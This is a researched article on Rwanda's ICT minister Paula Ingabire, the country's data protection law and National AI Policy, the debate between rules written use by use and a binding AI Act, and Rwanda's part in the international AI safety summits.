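# Paula Ingabire and Rwanda's National AI Policy

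## Paula Ingabire, the ICT ministry and the Kigali technology policy centre

Paula Ingabire is a Rwandan politician and technology official who has served as the country's Minister of Information and Communications Technology (ICT) and Innovation since 18 October 2018. Her ministry, MINICT, is responsible for national policy on digital technology, including artificial intelligence. Since she took office, Rwanda has opened a technology policy centre in Kigali, the capital, and signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risk. Its Cabinet approved a National AI Policy in April 2023 and a National AI Agency in June 2026. The policy is a plan that courts cannot enforce. The most relevant enforceable law is a 2021 data protection law, on which the Kigali centre did some of its earliest work.

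Before taking the post, Ingabire was head of ICT at the Rwanda Development Board, the government's investment agency, where she led national e-government and cybersecurity projects, according to the World Economic Forum's *Paula Ingabire*. She also coordinated Kigali Innovation City, a government project to build a technology industry in Rwanda that would serve the whole continent, and the creation of Smart Africa, an initiative that promotes broadband as a source of economic growth. Most of this work involved building things and attracting firms, and the cybersecurity projects came closest to regulation.

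Since 2020 Ingabire has also sat on the board of trustees of the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of business and political leaders at Davos. She is a member of the advisory board for its network of technology policy centres. The Forum is MINICT's partner in the Kigali centre and the source of much of what has been published about the centre's achievements, so its accounts need checking against other sources where they exist.

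Ingabire is still in office. allAfrica's *Kagame Appoints New Ministers, Ambassadors* (2026) reports that President Paul Kagame named three new ministers on 10 June 2026, all at the infrastructure ministry. RNA News' *Uwacu Julienne a été nommée Ministre de la Fonction Publique* (2026) lists a further round of appointments in late October, which replaced the labour minister but not the ICT minister. Ingabire spoke as ICT minister at a youth event with Kagame on 21 October, according to allAfrica's *Use Social Media to Build Skills, ICT Minister Tells Youth* (2026). On 2 December the minister met executives of the Chinese technology group Alibaba to discuss cloud computing, financial technology and AI. allAfrica's *Rwanda, Chinese Tech Giant Explore Deeper Cooperation* (2026) calls the minister Paula Musoni, and Ingabire also uses that surname on social media.

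### What the minister controls

MINICT's *About The Ministry* gives the ministry's mission as developing and coordinating national policies and programmes on technology and innovation. In practice, the ministry drafts policies and Cabinet, chaired by Kagame, approves them. For example, Cabinet approved the National AI Agency on 8 June 2026, and the Office of the Prime Minister announced the decision, as allAfrica's *Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026) reported. Kagame appointed the agency's senior officials that October. Ingabire's power therefore lies mainly in deciding which proposals reach Cabinet and in what form, and in running the programmes Cabinet approves.

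Parliament must adopt a law and the President must promulgate it before it appears in the Official Gazette. A Cabinet policy does not go through those stages, so it cannot by itself create offences or fines for a private company.

Within the state, though, policy carries considerable force. The Digital Impact Alliance's *Rwanda* (2024), a case study of the country's data systems by an outside research body, describes power as centralised and says the government expects every ministry and agency to comply with its policies. Nearly all of them have joined Irembo, the online portal for public services, some only because they were forced to. The study also reports that millions of mobile SIM cards stopped working at midnight when the deadline for registering them passed. Such a government can carry out plans quickly, but it has had less practice drafting rules with the people who must follow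 them. The Kigali centre's first task was to fill that gap.

### The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution

The World Economic Forum runs a network of centres that work on how governments should handle AI, robotics and the other technologies of what it calls the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". According to the Forum's *C4IR Rwanda*, Rwanda signed its agreement in January 2020 and formally launched its centre, C4IR Rwanda, on 31 March 2022. MINICT hosts the centre. Crystal Rugege is managing director, with a small staff that includes a head of AI. Kagame opened the centre in person, and the Forum's *Rwanda Launches Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution, Joins Global Network* (2022) presented it as the first in Africa.

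The centre's mandate is to help design, test and refine rules for new technology, with data governance and AI as its two priorities. It does not issue rules itself, so a ministry must take up its proposals, and anything binding also requires action by a regulator or Parliament.

Ingabire told The New Times, a Kigali daily, on the day of the launch that the centre was a "do-tank" rather than a think-tank. Its method, in rough outline, is that government and a company agree on provisional rules for a new product, the company runs a pilot under them, and officials revise the rules based on the results before anyone extends the product nationwide. Ingabire's model was the draft drone policy that had allowed Zipline, a drone delivery company, to start flying in Rwanda, and she wanted the centre to make such exercises systematic.

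Ingabire told the newspaper why AI and data were chosen from the technologies the Forum's phrase covers. AI raised problems of privacy, inclusion and equity that Rwanda needed to get ahead of. It was also widely expected to be the next great source of productivity, adding over $10 trillion in output by 2030 on some projections. Data had to come first because the other technologies depend on it. In *How Rwanda can leverage the Fourth Industrial Revolution to strengthen post-COVID-19 resilience*, an article for the launch, she also argued that governments everywhere had failed to regulate at the speed of the technology, so an African country that learned to do it faster would gain an advantage over richer ones. On this view, good regulation helps a small country attract firms that want somewhere to experiment.

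The first tests were in health care. The company Babylon ran a pilot of AI triage, in which software helps a call-centre nurse ask about a patient's symptoms and choose where to send the patient next. The pilot adopted the Forum's framework for medical chatbots, and Ingabire wrote that it had examined safety, accountability and transparency. A commercial medical service was therefore working to an agreed set of checks while Rwanda still had no AI policy. The Forum reported that the service handled more than 4,000 consultations a day, but its announcement gave no figures on errors or patient outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the framework made triage safer.

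In a smaller project, C4IR Rwanda worked with the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, the national health agency, to validate software from Insightiv, a start-up that uses AI to read medical scans. The three also designed a framework for sharing the data that validation requires, since a start-up cannot show that its product works on Rwandan patients without access to Rwandan scans. Ingabire expected an agreement with the Novartis Foundation and Norrsken East Africa to let C4IR Rwanda offer similar help to 30 start-ups. C4IR Rwanda also helped MINICT and the German development agency GIZ write the National AI Policy.

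### What the centre did on the data protection law

The largest achievement claimed for the centre is its role in Rwanda's data protection law. The World Economic Forum's launch announcement credited it with "a leading role" in developing the legislation, and the Forum's *Rwanda's AI strategy* later called it "instrumental". The law appeared in the Official Gazette on 15 October 2021, more than five months before the centre opened, but the centre's team had been at work since the 2020 agreement. It is less clear what the team contributed to the law.

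MINICT's *Rwanda Passes New Law Protecting Personal Data* credits the Rwanda Information Society Authority, the state's digital agency, with initiating the consultation on the data protection law in January 2020, and describes C4IR Rwanda as supporting it. According to the Digital Impact Alliance, the government already had a draft when the centre became involved, but a law affecting every business and citizen needed broad agreement, and mistrust among companies and civil society groups was high. The centre's first task was to make sure the draft reflected those groups' views before it went to Parliament. Over many months, its staff held public and private consultations, recruiting participants through the Private Sector Federation, the national business association.

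The second contribution was expertise from abroad. According to the World Economic Forum's *Rwanda digital transformation*, the network of centres assembled international specialists to advise on the law, and the government of Bahrain shared its experience of writing a similar one. These accounts support a more modest description than "leading role". C4IR Rwanda ran much of the consultation on an existing draft and brought in outside advice, while state agencies and Parliament made the law.

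The World Bank's *Policy and Regulatory Framework* records multiple additions and revisions from private firms during the consultation. Most of the firms were in the financial sector, which holds much sensitive customer data. Cabinet approved a draft on 27 October, The New Times reported, and the Chamber of Deputies adopted it on 6 May 2021, with further review to come.

At that point the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 raised two objections in *Rwanda data protection bill must incorporate free speech safeguards*. It argued that the draft had no exemption for journalism, so reporters would have to register with the authorities and describe the personal data they held, which could put their sources at risk. It also argued that the proposed enforcer, the National Cyber Security Authority (NCSA), lacked independence and had a mandate confined to cybersecurity, and it called for a separate data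 protection authority. The consultation had drawn many comments from business, but the government kept the NCSA as enforcer in the final text, and none of the law's 70 article headings mentions journalism.

### What the law requires

The Official Gazette's *Law relating to the protection of personal data and privacy* (2021) covers anyone who handles personal data in Rwanda, and anyone abroad who handles the data of people located there. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person. The law distinguishes the "data controller", who decides how to process the data, from the "data processor", who processes it on the controller's behalf under a written contract. A clinic that buys a triage service would normally be the controller, and the software company would be the processor.

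When processing relies on consent, that consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and a person may withdraw it at any time as easily as they gave it. A parent or guardian must normally agree for a child under 16. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, which includes health, race, political opinion, religious belief and biometric details. A controller may process such data only with the person's consent, to meet legal obligations or exercise legal rights, to protect someone's vital interests, for preventive medicine and public health, or for archiving, research and statistics. The clinic in the example could therefore have a lawful basis without asking each patient if its purpose fell under public health.

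The law would still require it to log each time someone collects, alters, opens, discloses, combines or erases personal data, with the reason and the time, and the NCSA may inspect the log. After a data breach, the controller has 48 hours to inform the NCSA. Hogan Lovells' *Key features of the new Rwandan data protection law* notes that this is stricter than the European Union's rule.

Several of the law's provisions apply to AI without mentioning it. Article 21 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based on automated data processing. The law also defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to assess or predict such things as a person's health, finances or performance at work. The National Cyber Security Authority's *Obligations of the data controller and the data processor* shows that the provisions on high-risk processing extend to new technologies. These provisions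 apply only where personal data is involved, so a system that forecasts rainfall from satellite images would fall outside the law even if it performed badly.

The rules on sending data abroad matter more to Rwanda than they might to a country with large data centres of its own. A company needs a certificate from the NCSA to store personal data outside Rwanda. Transfers abroad need the NCSA's authorisation, the person's consent or another listed ground, such as the performance of a contract. Because the law allows data to leave but in many cases requires the NCSA's approval, the Forum is only partly right to present it as a departure from the worldwide trend towards restricting the movement of data. MINICT argued for the law partly on commercial grounds, saying that without recognised standards Rwandan firms could lose cross-border business and foreign investors might stay away.

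### Who enforces it

The National Cyber Security Authority (NCSA) keeps the register of controllers and processors, investigates complaints and oversees the law as a whole, as set out in its *Tasks and powers of the supervisory authority*. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reported that the NCSA opened its data protection office on 31 March 2022, at the same event as the launch of C4IR Rwanda. The office's former head, Eraste Rurangwa, has been permanent secretary of Ingabire's ministry since September 2025. He is the country's most experienced data protection official, and his knowledge is useful to a ministry that writes digital policy, but his appointment does little to answer ARTICLE 19's concern about the regulator's distance from the government.

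DataGuidance's *Rwanda* lists administrative fines of 2 million to 5 million Rwandan francs, or 1% of global turnover. The fixed fines come to a few thousand US dollars at most, so only the turnover-based fine would matter to a large technology company. The law also creates criminal offences, including the unlawful sale of personal data.

Organisations had two years to prepare, until 15 October 2023. More than two years later, the allAfrica opinion article *Why 2026 Is the Year of Accountability for Data Controllers and Processors* (2026) still urged them to treat compliance as a duty that the NCSA would now enforce.

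## What the National AI Policy commits Rwanda to

The National AI Policy covers AI systems whether or not they handle personal data, unlike the data protection law. It contains 14 recommendations and a five-year plan, from the 2023/24 financial year to 2027/28, with a lead institution for each activity. MINICT published a summary as *The National AI Policy*. The full document also contains budgets and chapters on five sectors: health care, banking and digital payments, e-commerce and trade, transport, and agriculture.

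### Who wrote it, and when

MINICT wrote the policy with the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA), whose responsibilities include telecommunications. C4IR Rwanda, GIZ's AI programme FAIR Forward and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, helped them. More than 120 people took part in eight workshops, and the drafters ran eight surveys, held interviews and assessed the state of AI in the country. The summary does not list the participants, so it is hard to judge how many came from outside government and business.

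Cabinet approved the policy on 20 April 2023, according to Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*, but the text seems to be older. The Digital Watch Observatory, an online library of digital policy, dates its copy, MINICT's *The National AI Policy of Rwanda* (2022), to April 2022. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, MINICT issued a framework for measuring the country's readiness for AI on 3 October 2022, and that framework already used most of the policy's priority areas. The drafters had probably settled the substance by the end of 2022, though they may have updated the timetable before the Cabinet meeting, since the calendar of activities starts in 2023/24.

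### Skills, infrastructure and data

The policy has six priority areas. Three are "enablers" (skills, computing infrastructure and data), two are "accelerators" (adoption of AI by government and by business), and one is a "safeguard" (ethics guidelines).

Skills, the subject Ingabire stresses most, is the largest area, with 21 activities. The recommendations are to retrain the workforce, fund university teaching and research in AI, update what schools teach, and make it easier for students and professionals to move between Rwanda and other countries. Much of the work belongs to another minister, as the Ministry of Education leads nine of the activities, including new AI and data modules for the school curriculum and a scheme to train teachers. Ingabire's own ministry, MINICT, leads or shares only two. A new office inside MINICT would lead four more, including tax relief and grants for employers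 who retrain their staff.

The plan measures success in skills by counting such things as professionals trained, graduates of AI and data science courses, and citations of AI papers. It also counts "skills export", meaning Rwanda-trained specialists who emigrate or work remotely for employers abroad, as a success, even though the policy recommends attracting and retaining talent.

The policy's infrastructure aims are to make computing power cheaper for Rwandan firms and researchers and for Rwanda to host cloud services for the continent. The Rwanda Information Society Authority (RISA) leads or shares half of the 18 activities, such as a national survey of readiness for cloud computing. The indicator for computing power is the change in the cost of cloud resources in Rwandan francs. This is a sensible measure because a start-up would feel the change directly, although the figure would also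 move with the exchange rate. The indicator for the continental hub is a blueprint for a very large data centre, so Rwanda could meet it without building the centre.

The data area has seven activities that respond to a shortage of accessible digital data. Much of the country's data is not digital, and most of what ministries and companies hold is closed to outsiders. MINICT and C4IR Rwanda would set up a task force to write protocols for sharing data safely. C4IR Rwanda would also draft procurement guidelines that reward data sharing in public projects. The indicators are the size, in bytes, of the open data ready for AI use, and the number of times people access or download it. Size is a poor measure of value, because an archive of satellite images can easily be larger than a more useful collection of texts in Kinyarwanda, the national language.

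### Adoption by government and business

The public-sector area has ten activities. MINICT would run a programme to teach regulators, policymakers and legislators about AI, measured by the number of civil servants trained. The public procurement authority would work with MINICT and C4IR Rwanda on guidelines for buying AI systems, then train purchasing officials to evaluate products against them. The indicator for public services is the number of AI systems that government bodies adopt. C4IR Rwanda would also develop an annual index of the country's readiness for AI, and the indicator for this activity is Rwanda's position in an international ranking.

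For business, the 12 activities include a task force to choose five "National AI Projects" and a fund to invest in AI start-ups alongside private investors. MINICT and C4IR Rwanda would run the task force, and MINICT would set up the fund. The indicators are the number of AI products in use in the Rwandan market and the value of venture capital investment.

Ingabire was more specific at the policy's launch in June 2023. According to allAfrica, she promised early warnings for farmers based on better weather prediction, and software to plan the routes and timetables of Kigali's buses. She also listed education, manufacturing and public administration among the sectors with the most to gain, though none of them is among the five sectors in the policy.

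C4IR Rwanda, which has a small staff, leads or shares responsibility for 19 of the plan's 75 activities, or about a quarter. All 19 are in data, government adoption and business adoption.

### RURA's ethics guidelines

The safeguard area has seven activities, built around RURA's *Guidelines on the Ethical Development and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*. MINICT and RURA would promote the guidelines, hold a yearly forum on how people use them, and revise them every three years. RURA would also open regulatory sandboxes, which let a company test a product under supervision before general release. The indicators are the numbers of companies and government institutions that use the guidelines.

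It is unclear whether the guidelines themselves ever came out. MINICT's summary describes them as published. A UNESCO specialist told The New Times that they were still awaiting publication, and RURA's *Policies, Laws and Orders* lists the National AI Policy but not the guidelines. The fullest account of their content comes from Victor Muvunyi, a senior technologist at MINICT, who described five principles to The New Times in June 2024:

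- Beneficence: AI systems should do good for human wellbeing.
- Non-maleficence: they should not harm society.
- Autonomy: people should keep control, and systems should not manipulate them.
- Justice: developers should prevent bias, stigmatisation and discrimination.
- Explicability: there should be transparency about how a system works and how its makers built it.

The first four are the standard principles of medical ethics. In another interview with The New Times, Muvunyi gave the same five and added "among others", so the list may be incomplete. As an example, he said lending software may favour applicants with stable jobs and so unfairly refuse people whose work is irregular, and the principles would guide an audit of the model. But they do not settle the audit's result, because irregular income is relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. A lender would need a more exact rule to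 know when relying on that information becomes unjust. The plan leaves such rules to a forum of regulators, who would discuss guidelines for particular sectors.

### The Responsible AI Office and the Presidential Council

The policy recommends that MINICT set up a Responsible AI Office in the first year. The office would coordinate the many institutions in the plan, represent Rwanda in international bodies, and monitor and evaluate progress. It would therefore evaluate a programme it was also leading. An entry in an OECD database shows that no evaluation had taken place by December 2025, though the government foresees one, according to the OECD's *The National AI Policy* (2025).

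The *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026), from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, says Rwanda established the office through the policy. For this it cites the policy document, which only proposes the office. Muvunyi's June 2024 interview is better evidence, since he said the ministry had already set up an AI office. iAfrica reported that the new National AI Agency takes over that office's responsibilities.

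The policy also promises a Presidential Council on AI, a group of academics and industry leaders who would advise government and business. The council is not among the activities in the published plan, so it has no lead institution, date or indicator.

### The budget

The plan needs $76.5 million over five years, of which at least $1.2 million was already funded, The New Times reported. If the funded amount was close to that minimum, the government had less than 2 per cent of the money when Cabinet approved the policy. It was still seeking almost all of the total, as the headline of allAfrica's *Rwanda Seeks U.S.$76 Million for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) indicated.

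The newspaper wrote that it had "learnt" the total but named no official or document. The total most likely comes from the full policy, which has a budget for each priority area. MINICT left those budgets out of its summary, so the evidence for the total is the newspaper's report. The same article gave a government prediction that Rwanda's AI ecosystem could be worth $589 million within five years. That number looks provisional, because the plan includes a market study to forecast AI's economic impact.

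### The claim that 70 per cent of the policy is about skills

Ingabire said at the launch that "70 per cent of the policy is focused on skills" and that this was intentional (Nkurunziza, 2026, *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency*). This can be checked against the published plan's 75 activities, which the table counts by area. The plan numbers them 1 to 73 but uses 49 and 50 twice. The table's last column adds activities outside the skills area whose main purpose is to train people or raise their awareness, such as workshops for managers on data sharing.

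| Priority area | Activities | Training or awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 21 | 21 |
| Infrastructure | 18 | 2 |
| Data | 7 | 2 |
| Public sector | 10 | 4 |
| Private sector | 12 | 2 |
| Ethics guidelines | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 31 |

The skills area contains 28 per cent of the activities. The broader count gives 41 per cent, which is generous because it includes visas and job-matching from the skills area. To reach 70 per cent, 53 activities would have to be about skills. Skills also account for four of the 14 recommendations and four of the 13 pages of the published plan, both close to 28 per cent.

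Measuring by money could give a different answer. Seventy per cent of $76.5 million is about $54 million, which would leave about $23 million for everything else. That is possible, because scholarships, a teacher corps and school technology labs are expensive, while many of the infrastructure activities are only studies and roadmaps. But the plan also includes infrastructure upgrades and an investment fund, and without the budgets nobody outside government can confirm the split. In Paris in February 2025, Ingabire gave a lower figure, saying that talent made up "maybe 60 per cent" of the policy and strategy, according to The New Times (2025). Both figures are best read as a way of saying that skills come first.

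Others have built on this number. Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, puts skills at roughly 70 per cent of the policy's "substantive content" in an allAfrica opinion article, *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026). He argues that Rwanda deliberately taught people to understand AI before writing rules for it. The plan only modestly supports this reading. One activity, MINICT's programme for regulators, policymakers and legislators, aims to teach them how to regulate AI. Most of the others train workers, students and teachers. Some of those people may later work for a regulator, as Mugisha hopes, but the plan has no activity to recruit them.

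### Duties and risks

The published plan places no new legal duties on companies and sets no penalties. Its closest activities to enforcement are assigned to the National Cyber Security Authority, which would register and audit cloud providers and enforce the data protection law. That law already gave the authority the power to act. Government procurement may influence companies more. If the government's guidelines for buying AI required evidence that a product was safe and fair, firms would have to supply it to win public contracts, though a bank or private clinic buying the same product could ignore the guidelines.

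In *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence* (2026), Damien Hanyurwimfura, a professor at the University of Rwanda, sees the lack of clear enforcement mechanisms and of institutions able to monitor compliance as a barrier to responsible AI. The published plan supports this criticism, although Hanyurwimfura is careless about dates and at one point calls the policy "forthcoming". The New Times reported that MINICT has since proposed to cover AI in a revised version of the 2016 ICT law.

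The summary describes AI's benefits as "inextricably connected with risks" and addresses those risks through ethics and public trust. It does not mention catastrophic misuse, such as help with building weapons, or the possibility that people could lose control of an advanced system. RURA's principle of autonomy comes closest, but Muvunyi explained it as protecting individuals from manipulation. The dangers he named in his interviews were biased decisions, faked images, loss of privacy, and doctors who trust software too readily. These are reasonable priorities for a country that mostly buys AI from abroad. Timing may also explain the omission, since most of the drafting was probably done by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

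A more serious weakness is that the policy does not measure the harms it recognises. Its published indicators all measure activity, adoption, cost, investment or reputation. None counts complaints, errors or people treated unfairly by an AI system, and the plan has no procedure for reporting such incidents. If a hospital bought a faulty diagnostic tool, the purchase would count as progress under the plan because it would increase the number of AI systems in public use.

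## Ingabire's approach to AI rules and risk, and the case for a binding law

Rwanda's lack of a general AI law is partly a choice. Ingabire thinks officials should find out where AI is useful, deploy it there, and write rules for the problems each use raises. Her critics want Parliament to pass an AI Act that would bind companies whether or not the government has studied their products.

### Writing rules use by use

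Ingabire set out this position, known as use-case regulation, on a panel at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026) is machine-generated and misspells her name, so its wording may be slightly inaccurate in places.

The moderator, Rudra Chaudhuri of the Observer Research Foundation, asked how Rwanda balances governance against mass adoption. Ingabire said the government had accepted a trade-off. It concentrates on finding where AI could do the most good rather than on regulating, and makes rules "according to the use cases that we're implementing". She called this adaptive and contrasted it with "a very abstract regulatory framework" that might miss the real risks.

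One argument for this approach is that the risks of AI differ from use to use. Ingabire described software that helps community health workers diagnose patients, software that helps teachers plan lessons, and data services for farmers. If the health tool is wrong, a sick child may not get to hospital. A poor lesson plan wastes an hour, and the teacher can often spot it. A family could lose its harvest because of bad planting advice, and nobody would know for months. A law broad enough for all three could only require something like "appropriate" accuracy and oversight, and someone would still have to work out what that meant in a rural health post. Ingabire would start with that work, using evidence from the deployment. A government with few AI specialists would also avoid spending their time on uses that never arrive.

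Terah Lyons, head of AI and data policy at the bank JPMorgan Chase, supported her on the panel. Lyons favours rules by sector and judging the risk of each use separately, but she also wanted a global baseline and consistent rules across borders because her bank operates in more than 100 countries. Banks are a favourable example for sector rules because they answer to a supervisor that can inspect them, while a school that buys a lesson planner usually doesn't.

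Ingabire said Rwanda will not let a foreign company train its system on Rwandan data and "just leave us with an application". The company must train Rwandans and develop the product with them, which would create a "closed loop" with regulation. The idea seems to be that people who helped build a diagnostic tool know where it fails and can help write the rules for it. How well this works depends on what the company shares, because engineers who adapt a foreign model to a local task learn much less about how its maker trained it than about the task.

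Ingabire is more cautious about data. She said Rwanda, which is building a national data hub, did not want to wait for a crisis before worrying about who was using its data and why. She named the 2021 data protection law as the foundation for safeguards.

Ingabire has held the core of this view since at least 2022, when C4IR Rwanda opened and she wanted officials to learn from real products how to regulate. In 2023, according to an opinion article on allAfrica, she said she put skills first because without local talent Rwanda could neither sustain an AI industry nor manage the disruption it would bring.

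Under the centre's 2022 method, officials and a company agreed on provisional rules before a pilot began, but in New Delhi Ingabire described rules as growing out of uses already under way. This change in order may just reflect loose speech on a panel of about 25 minutes, since she also said that officials try to work out the risks unique to each application they deploy.

Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva shares her concern about dependence on foreign technology. In September 2026 he proposed three questions for telling whether a country takes part in the AI economy or merely serves as a market for it, according to *A Market, Not a Participant* (Whitehead, 2026).

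### The argument for an AI Act

In September 2024 a journalist at The New Times came across a fake video of a Rwandan soldier, which someone had made by matching a photograph of the soldier with a speech. In an article on allAfrica, the journalist called for an AI Act and a dedicated regulator, and wanted Parliament to write the AI policy into the penal code. The video is a better argument for a new criminal offence than for an AI Act, because Parliament could ban malicious fakes without regulating medical software or credit scoring.

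Moses Mugisha, the law student leader who praised the policy's emphasis on skills, made a more careful case for a binding law in November 2026. He thinks Rwanda has now built enough expertise to legislate. His argument on allAfrica starts from the five ethical principles in RURA's guidelines, which are policy commitments, so a company that ignores them breaks no AI-specific law. The risks grow as AI moves into machines that can injure people. Rwanda is attracting partnerships that collect data for humanoid robots, and dealers already sell imported vehicles with self-driving hardware, although nobody has certified those features for local use.

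The vehicles are Mugisha's best example, because regulating AI by use case provides no obvious point at which to review them. The government never chose to deploy self-driving cars, so no project team has had a reason to study how they would behave on Kigali's roads. If an owner managed to activate the feature and the car hit someone, he writes, it would be unclear under Rwandan law who was liable.

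He proposes an Act that would turn the principles into enforceable standards for high-risk and physical AI. Developers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) would have to assess the systems' risks continuously, and the National AI Agency would gain powers to enforce the law. Covering deployers matters because Rwanda imports most of its AI, and a Rwandan court can enforce the law against a hospital in Kigali more easily than against a developer in California.

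Mugisha's model is Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk continuously. Deployers have lighter duties under Article 26, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system, so Mugisha overstates Article 9 when he reads it as placing equivalent duties on them. Article 9 also does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates mainly through its vehicle-approval rules. The cars do need a rule before anyone uses the feature, but a transport regulator could write it without an AI Act, and Ingabire could fairly call the result use-case regulation.

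An Act has a clearer advantage with uses that the government doesn't know about. A private clinic can buy a diagnostic tool, or an employer can use software to reject job applicants, without involving any ministry. Rules developed through the government's own projects may take years to cover such uses. A general duty to assess high-risk systems would cover both as soon as it took effect, provided someone enforced it.

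John Palfrey, a law professor who heads the MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, said on the New Delhi panel that governments should not treat regulation and innovation as alternatives, because regulation sometimes prompts innovation. He also called for a stable regulatory regime. Stability is harder to offer if officials keep revising the rules as evidence comes in, but a company may prefer a rule that changes to one that never fitted its product.

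Kenya has proposed a general AI law. EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes the bill's extra duties for high-risk systems and its independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The bill is not yet evidence of how such a law would work in practice, but it shows that another East African government considers one feasible.

### The ICT law and the central bank's guidelines

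Ingabire's ministry, MINICT, plans to add AI to the 2016 ICT law. In an interview published no later than early April 2025, Fiacre Mushimire Niyigena, the ministry's director general for future planning, told The New Times that a revision of the law would set up a comprehensive framework for AI, with ethical guidelines, transparency requirements and accountability mechanisms. The revision would also cover data, financial technology, e-commerce and online content, and redefine the roles of seven public bodies, including RURA, the NCSA and the central bank.

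This plan is in slight tension with Ingabire's dislike of abstract frameworks, but the two are compatible if the law authorizes regulators to write the detailed rules for particular uses. Depending on its text, the law could also resolve much of Mugisha's complaint without a standalone Act.

Progress has been slow, and the government does not appear to have published a bill by early December 2026, at least 20 months after Mushimire described the plan. The government proposed the current ICT law in 2008 and approved it only in 2016, a delay that Mushimire attributed to extensive consultation. He said a dedicated task force would make the revision quicker. In November 2025 MINICT held a four-day workshop on ICT policy and law with international experts. MINICT said in *TechHubChronicles* (2026) that it expected the recommendations to inform "the next phase of policy and legal reforms".

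The financial sector has moved faster. On 4 June 2026, four days before Cabinet approved the National AI Agency, the National Bank of Rwanda issued rules on how financial institutions manage AI risk. According to RegAlert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2026), boards and senior managers must decide how much risk to accept and keep an inventory of their AI systems. Before deploying a high-risk system, they must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured study of the harm it could do. Institutions must also control the quality of their data, validate their models and watch for drift, the loss of accuracy when conditions no longer resemble the data a model learned from.

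The central bank's guidelines can be compulsory. The Rwandan law firm RR Associates, writing in Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), describes the bank's 2024 guidelines on sustainability reporting as mandatory for every institution it supervises. The AI guidelines probably have the same force, though they are not legislation and the penalty for a breach is unclear. The firm wrote that month that Rwanda had no specific AI law for finance, and it called for enforceable provisions on matters such as who is accountable for automated decisions.

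These guidelines are the best evidence for Ingabire's approach. According to RR Associates, Rwandan institutions already use AI for credit scoring, customer verification, fraud detection and compliance monitoring. The central bank responded with rules for the sector it supervises. Before that, a refused borrower's main protection was the data protection law's article on automated decisions. But the central bank already approved bank directors, and since 2018 it had required banks to have a board committee on information technology. A regulator of clinics or schools may have to build that kind of supervision first.

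### The Bletchley Declaration and later summits

Ingabire attended the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments met to discuss the risks of AI. Rwanda joined 27 other countries and the EU in the Bletchley Declaration; Kenya and Nigeria were the only other African signatories. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is mainly about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day.

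The signatories recognised that such models could cause great harm through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second risk is that a system might act against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they might fail to stop it. The countries were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". The British government told Parliament that attendees had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

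The Bletchley Declaration required very little of its signatories. The countries resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own risk-based policies, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. There were no penalties or inspections, and each country's policies could differ according to its circumstances, so use-case regulation is compatible with the declaration. The signatories placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on the developers of frontier AI, of which Rwanda has none, and said they should test and evaluate their systems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, welcomed this emphasis and pointed out in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) that those developers are mostly well-resourced technology companies.

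Even so, the signatories agreed to work on safety policies for these risks, with testing tools and expertise inside government. Rwanda's National AI Policy came earlier, and its published summary does not cover catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Judging by their published descriptions, the domestic measures since then address other problems.

In May 2024, Rwanda was one of 27 countries named, with the EU, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The ministers were more specific about AI's risks than the Bletchley signatories. According to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), they warned that AI could help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, and that a model could "evade human oversight". Rwanda did not join the previous day's leaders' declaration,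 reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), but only ten countries and the EU did, so its absence is little evidence of its views.

By February 2026 the emphasis had moved towards sharing AI's benefits. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) names Rwanda among the supporters of the statement from India's AI Impact Summit. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the United States and China also endorsed the statement, a non-binding agreement on inclusive, human-centric AI. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) lists respect for national sovereignty among the declaration's themes.

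Ingabire told the New Delhi panel that the summits had begun with safety and governance and were now about impact and implementation, a change she seemed comfortable with. At the next summit, she wanted to see that impact measured and to hear from communities that AI had helped or harmed. She also offered to host a summit in Rwanda.

Chaudhuri also asked Ingabire whether a global compact on AI was possible, recalling that Bletchley had aimed for one on risk. She said it was, if countries agreed on shared standards that were "non-negotiables" for everyone building and deploying AI, and then adapted them to their own languages, cultures and problems. In one respect this is more ambitious than Bletchley, where countries only encouraged developers to be open about their plans. But Ingabire did not name any non-negotiables, which are the hard part, or say who would enforce them. A country can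 adapt a rule on medical chatbots to its own clinics with little effect on other countries, but if it relaxed a rule meant to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons, every other country would share the danger.

Rwanda has some opportunities to work out the details of its AI rules. A 2024 New Times headline linked from allAfrica said Rwanda would lead work with Singapore on an AI governance playbook for small states. By July 2026, Kagame was co-chairing a new global commission on AI, according to another headline linked there.

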